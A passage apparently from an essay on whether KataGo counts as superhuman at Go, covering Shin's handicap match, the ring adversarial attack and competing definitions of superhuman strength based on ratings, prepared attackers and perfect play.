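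Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely. A player with a 30% chance of winning each game would win at least two of three about 22% of the time. Shin told Seoul Shinmun (*AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다*, 2026) that he had never won with two stones in practice, even against weaker set-ups of KataGo. He also said he couldn't be confident of beating it consistently with that handicap, and he considers a win without one impossible.

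The reports mention no ring attack or other known exploit. Shin did plan around the fact that KataGo always chooses the move it rates best, and he noticed that it doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. A likely reason is that its search predicts the opponent's replies with its own network, so a trap that would fool only a person looks like a bad move. This is a weakness in handicap games, where White has to rely on Black's mistakes, but it doesn't make KataGo misjudge who is winning.

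The match therefore provides little evidence about whether KataGo's blind spots remain. It also took place just before KataGo's self-play began moving to transformers, so Shin presumably faced one of the older convolutional networks.

KataGo's odd second move in the first game exposed a small version of the same problem in a human player. Shin estimated that the move was slightly bad, but it led him away from the positions he had prepared. The ring adversary uses much worse moves to lead KataGo away from positions covered by its training, with much greater success.

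### What should count as superhuman?

*Adversarial policies in Go*, a website about the ring attack, describes KataGo with 4,096 visits as superhuman and reports in the next sentence that the researchers' adversary nearly always beats it. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* takes the opposite view in its title. Both sides agree about what happened in the games but disagree about which opponents or positions a program has to handle to count as superhuman.

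The researchers used Elo ratings to measure strength against typical opponents. They called a program superhuman if its rating was higher than that of the top-ranked person, and strongly superhuman if it led by 500 points. They estimated that KataGo reaches the first level at about 128 passes of search and the second at about 512.

People rank one another by overall results against a range of opponents, and this measure predicts the results of ordinary games well. A champion is still considered the best player even if one rival has found an opening that gives them trouble. Testing this kind of strength in programs takes many games against varied opponents, including enough people to connect the programs' ratings to the human scale. Handicap matches can help when games without a handicap would be too one-sided.

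But a 500-point rating lead gives little protection against someone who knows a blind spot. If a person rated 500 points below the system could force the blind spot in 90% of games, and won each time they did, they would win about 91% of all games.

**Strength against the best preparation.** The essay argues that preparation is part of the game. Someone who beats the chess champion Magnus Carlsen with a line a computer found has still beaten him, because players win by knowing things their opponents don't. On this view, Pelrine's wins count in full, and a program that loses repeatedly to a prepared amateur isn't superhuman.

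One commenter replied that finding the ring attack had taken around a tenth of KataGo's training compute. If someone could query a simulated Carlsen millions of times, the commenter doubted that a person who used the result to win would really have beaten him. The essayist answered that a person can't memorise a whole tree of winning lines and has to learn a general idea and apply it in new positions, which is what tactics are. He also doubted that such a search would find a flaw in Carlsen's play that a weak player could use.

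Nobody can run that search, so the comparison with people remains partly a guess. People also change their play after a few losses, whereas the attackers trained against a frozen copy of the program. The author's position still seems stronger on the ring attack, because Pelrine carried it out without a computer's help and people have used it against several programs. Testers working to this standard should give attackers time, compute and access to the program, and report how much of each the attackers needed and whether the program could learn between games.

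Strength can mean correct play in every legal position, which is close to what Zhou and Riis mean by an expert. This standard doesn't depend on the opponents, and an exact solver can check whether a program meets it. It matters most when the program doesn't choose how it reaches a position, as when someone asks it to analyse a game between other people.

It is too strict as a definition of superhuman, though. No person plays perfectly either, and a program that errs in one in 29,000 chess endings is surely more accurate than any grandmaster. In the essay's original wording, Go was no longer "solved", and readers objected that a solved game is one whose result under perfect play is known. AlphaZero-style programs have not achieved perfect play even in Connect Four, which computers solved long ago.

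A more useful version would require the program to do at least as well as the best people in every kind of position. The 2022 KataGo did not meet this standard, since a person with a few months' experience might have saved some of the rings it lost. Researchers could test for this by giving people and programs the same positions and reporting the results separately for each kind, because an overall average, like a rating, would hide a blind spot.
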